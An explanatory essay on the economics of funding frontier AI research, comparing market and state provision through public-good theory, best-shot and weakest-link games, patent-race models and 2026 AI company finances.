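# Market and state provision of frontier AI research when only the best result counts

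## What is being asked, and who pays for frontier AI research now

Frontier AI research is work meant to produce AI systems more capable than any that exist, or to make such systems safe. A handful of private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do most of it and compete for the same customers, staff and computer chips. Governments pay for much other science, and some people want them to take a much larger part in this field too, up to running a single national programme.

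In most industries the tenth-best product still makes money. In frontier AI, one discovery may make the runners-up nearly worthless, with customers paying almost everything to whoever gets there first. The first question is whether firms competing for that one result will do the right research. They might do too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people, or too much, because each firm is chasing a prize that a rival would otherwise have won. They might also spend a sensible total on the wrong projects. Even if the market does poorly, whether a state could do better is a separate question.

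### Why knowledge is hard to sell

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A street lamp, for example, lights the whole street whoever pays for it, so each household does best if its neighbours pay. Economists call it free riding when a household leaves the payment to others. If every household does this, the street stays dark, even though all of them would have been glad to pay a share.

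Knowledge is much the same. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information, which costs money to produce and next to nothing to pass on. The best price for an existing discovery is therefore just the cost of transmitting it, since any higher price turns away people who could have used it at no loss to anyone. But at that price, nobody earns back the cost of making the discovery. A patent restores the incentive to invent, but some people who would have used the invention for free then go without it.

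Even a seller with a patent has trouble charging for information, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patent law also could not cover every use of a discovery. In Arrow's example, someone finds through elaborate tests that a certain metal withstands high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason owes the discoverer something, and so do a second inventor who goes on to test chemically related metals and the people who benefit from what that inventor finds.

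Arrow concluded that free enterprise invests too little in research, especially basic research, whose results are used mainly in other people's research. Risk makes the shortfall worse, because a firm cannot insure itself against a failed project. Such insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed.

Richard Nelson had similarly argued in 1959 that private funders spend too little on basic research when it is worth more to society than to them. He therefore wanted government to pay most of the cost and universities to do most of the work, since universities are more inclined to publish. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of this but objected to explaining public institutions purely as fixes for market failure, a habit both early papers had encouraged. Showing that firms do a job badly does not establish which institution would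 do it well.

Applied research has spillovers, as basic science does. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) describes how other firms free-ride on improvements from applied research. Terence Kealey, by contrast, argued in a 1996 book, the subject of Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian*, that science would do better without government support. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of public support for computing research, took several theoretical objections to subsidy seriously, but on the empirical record it still sided with the general presumption that research gets too few resources without public money.

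Frontier AI only partly fits this account. A company can keep a trained model on its own servers and charge for every use, which excludes people who do not pay. Each answer also occupies chips that nobody else can use at the same time. The ideas behind the model are harder to keep private. Arrow pointed out that staff carry information from firm to firm, and that using information productively tends to reveal it. A published method for making models safer is close to a pure public good. The classic argument therefore applies most strongly to open science and safety results, and much less to the model that a firm rents out.

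### How much is enough

For an ordinary good, such as bread, each buyer compares the price with the benefit of one more loaf to that buyer alone. A public good needs a different rule, because everyone enjoys the same unit. The economist Paul Samuelson stated it in 1954: add up what one more unit is worth to each person, and compare the total with what that unit costs. The right amount is the one at which

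$$MB_1 + MB_2 + \dots + MB_n = MC,$$

where $MB_i$ is the marginal benefit to person $i$ (the value to that person of one more unit) and $MC$ is the marginal cost.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe can all use the results of a research project, and that each month of work costs $100.

| Month of research | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Worth to Chloe | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $110 | $50 | $40 | $200 | $100 |
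| Second | $60 | $35 | $25 | $120 | $100 |
| Third | $30 | $20 | $10 | $60 | $100 |

If the three act separately, Ana pays for the first month, because it is worth $110 to her alone. Ben and Chloe use the results for free. Nobody pays for the second month, since even Ana would lose $40 by it. Yet that month is worth $120 to the three together, so they pass up a gain of $20. The third month is not worth its cost to anyone, singly or jointly. The right amount is two months and they get one. Asking each of them to name a fair share of the second month's bill may not help, since anyone who expects to pay according to the answer has a reason to understate it. (The example also takes for granted that each month's work adds to the last, which fails for goods whose amount depends on the single best effort.)

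Someone who knew every figure in that table and cared only about total value to society would fund two months. Economists call this imagined decision-maker the planner and use the planner's choice as a benchmark. If a market falls short of it, somebody could in principle collect the missing gain, but a government would not necessarily do so.

A real government has no such table, and it has voters, budgets and agencies with their own habits. After concluding that some body outside the profit system would have to finance research, Arrow asked how that body would decide how much to spend and how it would keep the spending efficient. He hoped, at best, for a rough adjustment of the amount based on past rates of return. He also cited Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, who had argued that governments are biased against risky projects and centralise too much. Clancy, Esche and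 colleagues (2026) write in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, a guide for officials who fund research, that a policymaker may have little idea which technical routes are feasible, and that an agency without guidance will tend to fall back on the funding methods it has always used.

### Paying, directing and carrying out

"State provision" can mean that a government pays for research, that it directs the research by choosing the problems and perhaps the methods, or that it carries the research out with its own staff and buildings. Arguments about AI policy often don't distinguish between these. The table lists them separately for some familiar arrangements.

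| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| University grant | Government | Mostly the researchers, within a field that the agency chooses | University |
| Defence contract | Government | Government sets the goal; the firm settles much of the method | Private firm |
| National laboratory | Government | Government, with advice from the laboratory's scientists | Laboratory staff on a government site, often under a contractor's management |
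| Frontier AI company in 2026 | Customers and investors | The company | The company |

Funders direct research to different degrees. Clancy and colleagues distinguish funders who name a problem area and pay for attempts, funders who specify a solution and pay only on success, and funders who pick capable people and let them choose what to work on. An agency can choose the wrong problem or set a target so loose that useless results qualify, and researchers left to themselves may drift towards whatever interests them.

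The columns of the table also affect one another, as Hitch showed in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would announce a competition for a new type of aircraft. Companies built prototypes with their own money, and the Air Corps flew them at Dayton, Ohio. The winner got a production contract, and the losers got nothing back. By the time Hitch was writing, a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, more than any aircraft company could risk. The Air Force now chose among drawings, then typically covered the winner's costs and added a fee. Competition ended once it had chosen. Tied to a single supplier, the Air Force began to supervise that supplier more closely than was normal anywhere else in private industry. Private firms did the work under both systems, but when the state paid for development, it also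 took over much of the direction.

An AI research programme is state-coordinated if a government directs its goals, money and main inputs, even if private companies employ all the researchers. A public effort can also involve private companies without becoming a market one. For example, the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science, draws on companies as well as national laboratories.

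### The money in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the clearest view of what frontier research costs because it had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.286 billion in revenue and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the compute spending went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.4 billion on computing for research in six months, not counting salaries.

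The pace has since picked up. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

Customers have been paying for nearly all of this. Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, so its revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs. The $80.7 billion net loss that made headlines came mostly from revaluing financial instruments. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. That money backs the company's future spending. Forlini (2026) reports the planned spending in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567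 billion on compute*, while Mowshowitz counts commitments of roughly $800 billion in the same filing.

In November 2026 Anthropic also turned to the stock market. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. On those preliminary terms the offering would total about $58 billion to $64 billion, nearly all of it for the company, since existing shareholders were selling only about 3% of the shares. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, a record at the time according to *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation* (Buntz, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so at least on paper it must do more than maximise profit. Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of others affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible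 development of advanced AI.

Older technology companies can pay for AI out of profits from their other businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned $132 billion in a year and Microsoft earned $133.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Clancy and colleagues put US federal spending on research and development at roughly $150 billion a year. Anthropic's compute bill alone now runs at more than a quarter of that. The comparison is rough, since the federal total covers every field, including weapons and medicine, with AI a small part, and some of Anthropic's chips serve customers. Still, it shows that a government wanting to match the leading companies in frontier AI would need a larger budget than it now gives any single field of civilian research.

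### Too little research, or the wrong research

Even with sums this large, the market may do too little research if the benefits to society are larger still. We can't tell from budgets alone, because the answer depends on the captured share (the fraction of a discovery's value to society that its discoverer receives) and on how much of each firm's gain is merely a rival's loss.

The mix of projects can be wrong even when the total is right. Arrow's paper makes an argument of this kind. If a product costs $10 to make and many firms compete to sell it at that price, an inventor who cuts the cost to $9 can charge the firms a royalty of $1. The price stays at $10, and the inventor collects the entire gain. An inventor who cuts the cost to $1 may earn most by letting the price fall to, say, $6.50, because sales then rise, but buyers keep part of the gain. The inventor's reward therefore falls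 short of the benefit only for the radical invention, so Arrow suspected a bias against major inventions, on top of the general shortfall.

The mix of frontier AI research could go wrong in other ways. Several companies might fund the same promising approach while one that seems less likely to succeed, but might turn out better, goes unfunded. They might also fund work that brings the next model to market sooner and neglect safety research that would help their rivals' customers as much as their own.

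The distinction matters for policy because the two problems have different remedies. A tax credit for all AI research would help if firms were spending too little overall. If instead they were all running the same experiment, the credit would mostly pay for more copies of it, and a state that wanted different research would have to help choose the projects.

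## Goods whose supply depends on the single best effort

When Ana, Ben and Chloe bought research by the month, each month's work added to the total. Many research results do not add up that way. If one team develops a vaccine that prevents 90% of infections and another develops one that prevents 60%, people want the better vaccine, and the money spent on the other has brought them almost no benefit. How contributions combine affects who will pay, how much a planner would spend, and whether backing several teams at once makes sense.

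### Three rules for combining contributions

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules. Let $x_i$ be what party $i$ contributes, and let $G$ be the amount of the public good that everyone then enjoys. The rules are

$$G = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \quad \text{(sum)},$$

$$G = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) \quad \text{(weakest link)},$$

$$G = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) \quad \text{(best shot)}.$$

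In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses the example of defending a city to illustrate three ways an outcome can depend on individual efforts. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work, their total effort matters. If the attackers will climb wherever the wall is lowest, only the lowest point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest wall matters.

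To see how the rules change people's incentives, suppose that a research result of quality $G$ is worth $8\sqrt{G}$ dollars to Ana and $10\sqrt{G}$ dollars to Ben, and that each unit of quality costs one dollar. Ana would buy 16 units on her own, where another unit is worth exactly what it costs her, and Ben would buy 25. If one person's spending is enough to supply them both, a planner would buy 81.

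Under the sum rule, if Ana has already bought 16 units, Ben will buy another 9, because they cost him $9 and are worth $10 to him. Ana can predict this, so she does best to buy nothing and let Ben pay for all 25.

Under the best-shot rule, Ben cannot add to Ana's 16 units. He would have to pay $25 for a separate result to get the same extra $10 of value, so he uses hers. Supply can therefore stop at 16, but it can also reach 25 if Ana expects Ben to pay and so does not pay herself.

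Under the weakest-link rule, neither can free-ride on the other, because a unit counts only if both pay for it. Ana will match Ben up to 16 units, and Ben has no reason to provide more than she does. A planner would choose only about 20 units, since each unit now costs $2.

| Rule | Supply if each acts alone | Planner's choice | Supply as a share of planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 25 | 81 | 31% |
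| Weakest link | Anything up to 16 | About 20 | Up to 79% |
| Best shot | 16 or 25 | 81 | 20% or 31% |

Free riding is worst under the best-shot rule because a contribution smaller than someone else's adds nothing. Everyone but the top contributor has a reason to give nothing, and the top contributor considers only their own benefit. Under the weakest-link rule, people who hold back reduce their own supply along with everyone else's. The danger there is mistrust, because if Ana and Ben each expect the other to do little, both do little.

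Varian finds that the contrast between the weakest-link and sum rules sharpens as more parties join. Under the weakest-link rule, identical parties choose the level a planner would choose, however many there are, provided they settle on the highest level they all want. Under the sum rule, their total effort stays the same as more parties join, while the total a planner would choose keeps growing.

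Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent to the sum rule, with the party that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost doing all the work. In the example, that party is Ben, but the outcome in which Ana pays is just as stable. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that a best-shot game has one equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody would gain by changing alone) for each party with a large enough stake, in which only that party contributes. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, likewise find that when attackers need only one good shot, those with the most to gain may leave all the work to one who gains less.

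The work may be done by someone other than the lowest-cost producer. For example, a company that badly wants a result might spend $10 million on it, even though a university could have produced it for $6 million, because the university had too little to gain to try.

### When nobody pays

Ana and Ben could at least buy quality a little at a time, but many results can't be bought in parts. Suppose ten parties would each gain 3 from a result that costs 20. Together they would gain 30, but a party that paid for it alone would lose 17, so none of them would pay for it alone.

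Small payments help only if the parties put them into the same project. Ten separate projects of 2 cost 20 in all, but the best of them is still a project of 2. If all ten parties pay 2 towards one project, each comes out ahead by 1. However, seven of them could also cover the cost, at about 2.86 each, and the other three would get the result for free. Six could not, because their combined gain would be only 18. Everyone would like to be one of the three, so the result may never arrive while they wait to see who pays.

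The problem can persist even when the result is worth its full cost to a single party. Suppose each party gains $b$ if anybody supplies the result, and the supplier pays a cost $c = b/2$. Each would pay if it knew nobody else would, but would rather someone else did. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

If the parties are alike and cannot agree on who should go, the equilibrium that treats them all the same has each one paying with some probability $p$. That probability must make paying and waiting equally attractive, or everyone would switch to the better option. A party that pays gets $b-c$ for certain. A party that waits gets $b$ unless the other $n-1$ parties all wait too. Therefore

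$$b-c = b\left[1-(1-p)^{n-1}\right], \quad\text{which gives}\quad (1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{c}{b}.$$

The chance that all $n$ parties wait is

$$(1-p)^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

With two parties and a cost of half the benefit, each pays half the time, and there is a 25% chance that nobody supplies the result. With ten parties, each pays only about 7% of the time, and the chance that nobody supplies it rises to 46%, even though the result is worth five times as much to the group. There is also a 17% chance that two or more of the ten pay for the same result.

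A planner would pick one party to do the work and split the cost among all ten. Each would then get 95% of the full benefit, compared with an average of 50% when each party decides at random whether to do the work. The parties could get the same average benefit by drawing lots, if they stuck to the outcome. The dilemma also has equilibria in which one party always does the work and the rest never do, so it may be enough that everyone regards one party as the obvious candidate.

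### Best-shot games played for money

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in a laboratory. In the best-shot game, one player chose how many units to provide, and a second player saw that number before choosing. Both received the value of the larger number, and each paid for the units they had provided.

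*Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) gives the payoffs from a later run of this game. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player, the second 95 cents, the third 90 cents and so on, and every unit costs 82 cents. If the first player provides nothing, the second earns the most by providing four units, since the fourth is worth 85 cents and the fifth only 80. The first player then earns $3.70 and the second 42 cents. A planner maximizing their combined earnings would provide twelve units, raising the total from $4.12 to $7.56.

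Harrison and Hirshleifer found that when players moved in turn, they behaved as the theory predicts under all three rules. Free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. When players chose at the same time, they progressed only partway towards the theoretical ideal.

The players in that experiment did not know that they all had the same payoffs, so a first player might have provided nothing without realising how lopsided the result would be. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of fairness and strategy*, therefore ran the best-shot game both with and without that information, for ten rounds against changing opponents. According to Roth and Erev, every first player who had the information learned to provide nothing before the tenth round. By then the most common outcome in both groups was zero from the first player and four from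 the second, but the informed group settled into this pattern faster.

This is surprising because people resist outcomes just as unequal in another experiment, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Proposers usually offer close to half. Prasnikar and Roth attributed the difference to what happens when the first player tries to be fairer. In the ultimatum game, a better offer is less likely to be rejected, so generosity tends to raise the proposer's earnings. In the best-shot game, a first player who provides one unit gives the second a reason to provide none, and earns only 18 cents. The players can't compromise by each providing some, because the smaller contribution is always wasted.

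In *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*, Duffy and Feltovich ran a longer version with 76 students over 30 rounds. On average, first players provided between 3 and 4 units in the first five rounds and about 1 in the last five. Letting players watch the results of another pair made no significant difference. When the first player provided nothing, second players provided about 3 units on average at the start and slightly fewer later, less than the 4 that purely selfish players would have provided to earn the most. Duffy and Feltovich suggest that some were trying to build a reputation for refusing to contribute.

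In these experiments, students played for a few dollars without talking to each other or signing contracts, whereas companies can do both. The experiments are good evidence that people learn to free ride when only the best contribution counts, but we can't use them to estimate how much research AI companies leave undone.

### When the runner-up still counts a little

Cornes and Hartley found that a payment between the players can help. Suppose two people each have an income of 8, and each one's wellbeing is their private spending multiplied by the supply of the good. Under the best-shot rule, one person spends 4 on the good and ends up with 4 × 4 = 16, while the other spends nothing on it and gets 8 × 4 = 32.

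Suppose the person who expects to pay instead gives 4 units of income to the other, who now has 12 and does best to spend 6 on the good. The giver gets 4 × 6 = 24 and the recipient gets 6 × 6 = 36, so both gain. The payment also settles who will provide the good. But a person who expected to free ride would refuse to make the payment, since 24 is less than the 32 they would get from free riding.

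The strict best-shot rule is an extreme case, because second-best results are rarely worthless. Cornes and Hartley therefore study a formula that covers the cases in between:

$$G = \left(x_1^{\rho} + x_2^{\rho} + \dots + x_n^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary sum of the contributions. As $\rho$ grows, the largest contribution counts for more, and the supply approaches the size of that contribution. With contributions of 10 and 6, the supply is 16 when $\rho$ is 1, about 11.7 when it is 2 and about 10.2 when it is 5. Goods with $\rho$ above 1 are called "better-shot" goods.

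A research field may have a best-shot incentive problem even if its runners-up produce something useful. In the two-person example, both people contribute under the sum rule, spending about 2.7 each for a total of 5.3. When $\rho$ is 2, smaller contributions still count for something, but if both people spent 2.7, either would do better by spending nothing. One therefore spends 4 and the other nothing, exactly as under the best-shot rule. Cornes and Hartley prove that, for preferences of this kind, the equilibria match those of the best-shot game once $\rho$ is large enough, apart from exact ties. They suspect that this holds much more widely.

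### How many attempts a planner would fund

So far, contributors have known what their money would buy. Researchers usually don't. Suppose that each attempt at a problem produces a result worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that only the best result gets used. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them come in below some value $x$ is $(x/100)^n$. It follows that the best of them is worth, on average,

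$$\frac{100n}{n+1}.$$

If each attempt costs 4, the planner's accounts look like this:

| Attempts | Average best result | Gain from the last attempt | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 4 | 46.0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 8 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 12 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 16 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 3.3 | 20 | 63.3 |

The planner funds four attempts, for a net value of 64. Three of the results will go unused, but they weren't a waste of money, because nobody knew beforehand which one would be the best. "Only the best counts" does not mean "fund only one". (Firms entering for private profit would generally choose a different number, since they also count what they take from one another.)

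Voluntary funding would support far too few attempts here. Suppose ten parties each receive a tenth of the value. The first attempt is worth 5 to each party, so one of them might pay the cost of 4. A second would add only 1.7 for each, so nobody would pay for it. The group would make one attempt instead of four, and the volunteer's dilemma could prevent even that one.

The right number of attempts depends heavily on the assumptions. If each attempt cost 20, the planner would fund only one, and if each cost 0.5, it would fund thirteen. A narrower spread of results also makes extra attempts less valuable. If every result fell between 40 and 60, the average attempt would still be worth 50, but a second would add only about 3.3, less than its cost of 4. Four teams using the same method on the same data may also get nearly the same result, in which case the planner would pay 16 for little more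 than the value of one attempt.

Running the attempts one at a time would save money. A patient planner would stop at the first result above about 72, which would take three or four attempts on average. The net value would be about 72, compared with 64 for parallel attempts. In this example, parallel research is worth the extra cost only if getting the result sooner is worth at least about 8.

All these figures assume that the planner can tell which result is best. A planner who chose blindly among four would get 50 on average, or 34 after paying 16 for the attempts, which is worse than funding a single attempt.

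### Which parts of frontier AI research fit

Scott Barrett, who studies international cooperation, sorts global public goods into five types in his book *Why Cooperate?*. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduced his scheme and applied it to AI. A shortened version looks like this:

| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Asteroid defence | Not normally |
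| Weakest link | The weakest effort | Eradicating a disease | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, once enough countries join |

Barrett is more hopeful about single-best-effort goods than Hirshleifer's rules might suggest. A large country might find it worth paying the whole cost of deflecting an asteroid, even though everyone else would benefit for free. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough to supply a public good whatever others do. The ten parties who each gained 3 from a result costing 20 included no such actor.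 Whether the world neglects a best-shot good therefore depends on how much the biggest beneficiary gains, as well as on the rule that only the best effort counts.

A mathematical proof fits the best-shot rule closely. Once someone has proved a theorem, everyone can use it, and another proof of the same theorem usually adds much less. Other mathematicians can check the proof, so there is little risk of choosing the wrong one. The fit is imperfect because a failed attempt may produce a technique that helps the next team.

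A stronger AI model is only partly a best-shot good. Most users would choose the best model if all models cost the same and were equally easy to get. But its owner can charge for access, so it does not need a volunteer to fund it, and the incentives to develop it come from the market, including any winner-take-all reward. Weaker models also keep prices down and may be good enough for simple tasks, which makes this closer to a better-shot case, where lesser efforts still have some value.

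An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. AI Impacts classed the technical problems of AI safety, taken in isolation, as single-best-effort problems. If governments led AI development and were not racing one another, it expected them to make a substantial attempt at solving these problems. A company receives a much smaller share of the benefit of a safer world than a large country does, so that share may not cover the cost of an attempt.

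Blomquist and colleagues place fundamental advances in robustness and in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) in the same category. They suggest concentrating resources on the key technical challenges and making sure the solutions can spread. Concentrating money on an important problem makes sense, but spending it all on one approach would usually be a mistake. The planner in the example bought four separate attempts at a single problem.

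Alignment methods are also harder to compare than proofs. A method may work well in tests but fail on a more capable model, and the developer might find out only after using it. Funding more attempts is worth less if nobody can reliably pick the best one, so better tests may be worth funding first.

Adoption of the method, by contrast, is a weakest-link good if one careless developer can cause a disaster that affects everyone. Blomquist and colleagues similarly recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI. They compare this to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak anywhere can spread.

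The best-shot and weakest-link rules can apply to the same method at different stages. As a rough illustration, suppose that

$$\text{safety} = (\text{lowest rate of adoption}) \times (\text{quality of the best method}).$$

If the best method scores 90 and the slowest developer applies only 20% of it, safety is 18. Improving the method to 100 raises safety to 20, while getting the slowest developer to apply 40% of the existing method raises it to 36. More research would be a poor use of the next dollar here, even though research is a best-shot good. The formula assumes that the slowest developer's systems are powerful enough to cause a disaster, so a small company with weak models may not limit overall safety.

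The best-shot rule can also describe a harm. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe depends only on the most advanced AI project, and that three developers have reached capability levels of 100, 80 and 70. If the two behind stop work, the risk stays where it was. If the leader drops back to 80, the risk falls to the level set by the developer now tied with it, and going further back achieves nothing more. In symbols,

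$$-\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \min(-x_1,\dots,-x_n),$$

so a harm that follows the maximum is the same thing as a safety benefit that follows the minimum. One willing party is enough to supply a best-shot good, and one unwilling party is enough to supply a best-shot harm. In Barrett's scheme, preventing it requires mutual restraint, which is hard to enforce.

AI Impacts applied the same category to the political danger that a government controlling a vastly superhuman AI might keep the benefits for its own country or its political allies. Protecting everyone else would require every such government to refrain from doing so.

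The assumption that risk depends only on the most advanced project is doubtful. A developer with a slightly weaker model and poor safeguards could be more dangerous than the leader. Risk would then depend on the most dangerous project, which may not be the most capable one.

### Where the label breaks down

Even a result that is clearly the best may do little good until people use it. Suppose an AI system for diagnosing disease scores 90 in tests but reaches 10% of hospitals, while another scores 60 and reaches half of them. If the benefit is quality multiplied by reach, the weaker system does more than three times as much good, 30 against 9. Each hospital that trains staff and installs equipment adds to the total benefit, so much of the work of getting a system into use follows the sum rule.

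Other goals need several results at once. Making a powerful model safe might require reliable training methods, tests that reveal hidden faults and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. Each could be a best-shot problem, since one good solution serves everyone, but the whole effort can fail if any one of them is left unsolved. If five problems must all be solved and each independently has an 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all five is about 33%. A planner would then spread money across the problems and might fund several attempts at whichever is furthest behind.

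The inputs needed to make a public good may not be public goods themselves. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, funding and specialised staff are all limited, and that those who control them can keep others from using them. Many parties may therefore want a safety result that only a few could produce. The volunteer's dilemma is misleading in such cases, because most of the ten supposed volunteers could not do the work.

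Sharing a result can also cause harm. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI systems safer also helps people build more powerful ones. Better ways to understand a model's internal workings, for example, could help both its overseers and a rival developer. Publishing a best-shot safety result might therefore make the most advanced project more capable and increase the risk. The case for sharing freely is stronger for safety work that is easier to separate from capabilities, such as testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms.

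Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global public good could weaken the responsibility of the leading developers and governments. Companies might invest less if they expected to pay for advances and then have to share them. There is also the volunteer's dilemma, in which each party becomes less likely to act as the number of possible volunteers grows. Calling AI safety everyone's job could make this worse, while an agreement that named a few capable developers and divided the cost would make clear who was supposed to act.

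## Rewards that go only to the winner, and the projects they select

The best-shot rule describes what society gains from research, not how researchers earn money. Under a winner-take-all reward, whoever produces the first or best result gets everything. A patent race combines the two, which may be why people often treat them as one idea, but each can occur without the other.

Suppose a government pays four teams the same salaries to develop a vaccine and then uses only the best one. Society's gain follows the best-shot rule, but no team earns more by winning. The reverse is true in a sales contest where a company gives a car to whichever of its ten agents sells the most. The other nine get nothing for their extra effort, but the company keeps the revenue from all ten.

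When both conditions hold, a researcher's pay can be far larger than what the research added.

### A prize of 90 for an improvement of 10

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) analyses two firms working on the same problem. Each firm chooses a project and pays its cost. The projects then produce results worth $x_1$ and $x_2$, which can stand for the quality of a product or for how early it arrives. Society receives $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The firm with the better result receives its full value, and the other receives nothing.

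Two of these assumptions exclude other problems. Inventors usually capture only part of a discovery's value, which discourages research, so the winner in the model captures all of it. The model also fixes the number of firms, because otherwise the wrong number might enter the race.

Suppose Ben's firm reaches 80 and Ana's reaches 90, in millions of dollars. Society would have had 80 without Ana, so her work added 10, but she earns 90. The other 80 is business stealing, since Ben would have earned it if she had stayed at home. In general,

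$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(x_1 - x_2,\ 0).$$

If $x_1$ is Ana's result, the last term is her contribution. When she wins, she earns $x_1$, which is her contribution plus a bonus of $x_2$, the value of the result she beat. The three biases that Dasgupta and Maskin describe all come from the pursuit of this bonus.

The bonus would disappear if the winner earned only its lead over the runner-up, which can happen under price competition. If Ben's product stays on the market, costs next to nothing to supply and appeals to the same customers, Ana can charge only about 10 before customers switch to his. A patent that shut Ben out would let her charge the full 90. Older and cheaper AI models usually stay on sale, so the leading AI company may earn much less than the prize assumed here. Dasgupta and Maskin themselves call winner-take-all an idealisation, and think that inferior inventions do earn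 something, but disproportionately little.

### Too much spending and too much risk

Suppose Ben is certain to reach 80, while Ana will reach either 90 or 70. Spending another $5 million would raise her chance of reaching 90 by ten percentage points. She spends the money because it adds $9 million to her expected earnings. A planner would not spend it, because the expected benefit to society rises by only $1 million. Dasgupta and Maskin generalise this in Proposition 4, where each firm picks a project with a higher expected yield and a higher cost than a planner would pick for it.

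Whether the winner earns too much or too little depends on how much of the value she captures and how close the rival is. If Ana captured only half, she would earn 45 for adding 10, which is still too much. If Ben had reached only 20, she would have added 70, and 45 would be too little.

Competition can also make firms take too much risk. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, Ben has a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Ana can choose an identical project or one whose result falls anywhere between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5, and she wins half the time with either. The averages work out as follows, before costs:

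| | Ana chooses 4 to 5 | Ana chooses 3 to 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's earnings | 2.33 | 2.61 | +0.28 |
| Ben's earnings | 2.33 | 2.28 | −0.06 |
| Best result, which society receives | 4.67 | 4.89 | +0.22 |

Society also gains from the wider spread, because it can use the best result and ignore a bad one. But Ana gains more than society does, since part of her gain is reward that Ben would otherwise have won. The wide project would often let her beat a result of 5, which she could never do with the narrow one. If the wide project cost 0.25 more, she would still choose it, but a planner would not. The market therefore takes too much risk only in comparison with a planner who already favors risk.

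Proposition 5 extends this to other projects, on the condition that good results are not too rare. If $f(x)$ is the density of results at $x$ (how thickly they cluster there), the condition is

$$1 + \frac{x}{f(x)}\,f'(x) > 0.$$

This means that when $x$ rises by 1%, the density must fall by less than 1%. The projects in the example meet this condition because their density is flat. If results twice as good were only a quarter as common, the condition would fail, and the bias could disappear or reverse. Research that mostly gives modest results, with a few spectacular exceptions, may fit this pattern. Without knowing the shape of the distribution for frontier AI, we can't conclude from this proposition that its developers take too much risk.

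In other models of patent races, whether the market takes too much or too little risk also depends on the shape of the distribution of discovery dates. De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, found that if the dates are spread symmetrically around their average, the market never takes too little risk and may take too much. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that the gap between private and social choices depends on how lopsided the distribution is and how much the competitors dislike risk.

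The case for excessive speed is stronger. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, lets each firm choose any probability distribution of discovery dates, with the cost depending on the whole distribution. At every date, a firm in the market is at least as likely to have made its discovery as it would be under a planner who gave all firms the same distribution. If a rival would have made the discovery in twelve months, finding it in eleven gives society one extra month of use but gives the finder the whole patent. (A firm in this much of a hurry might also cut back on safety.)

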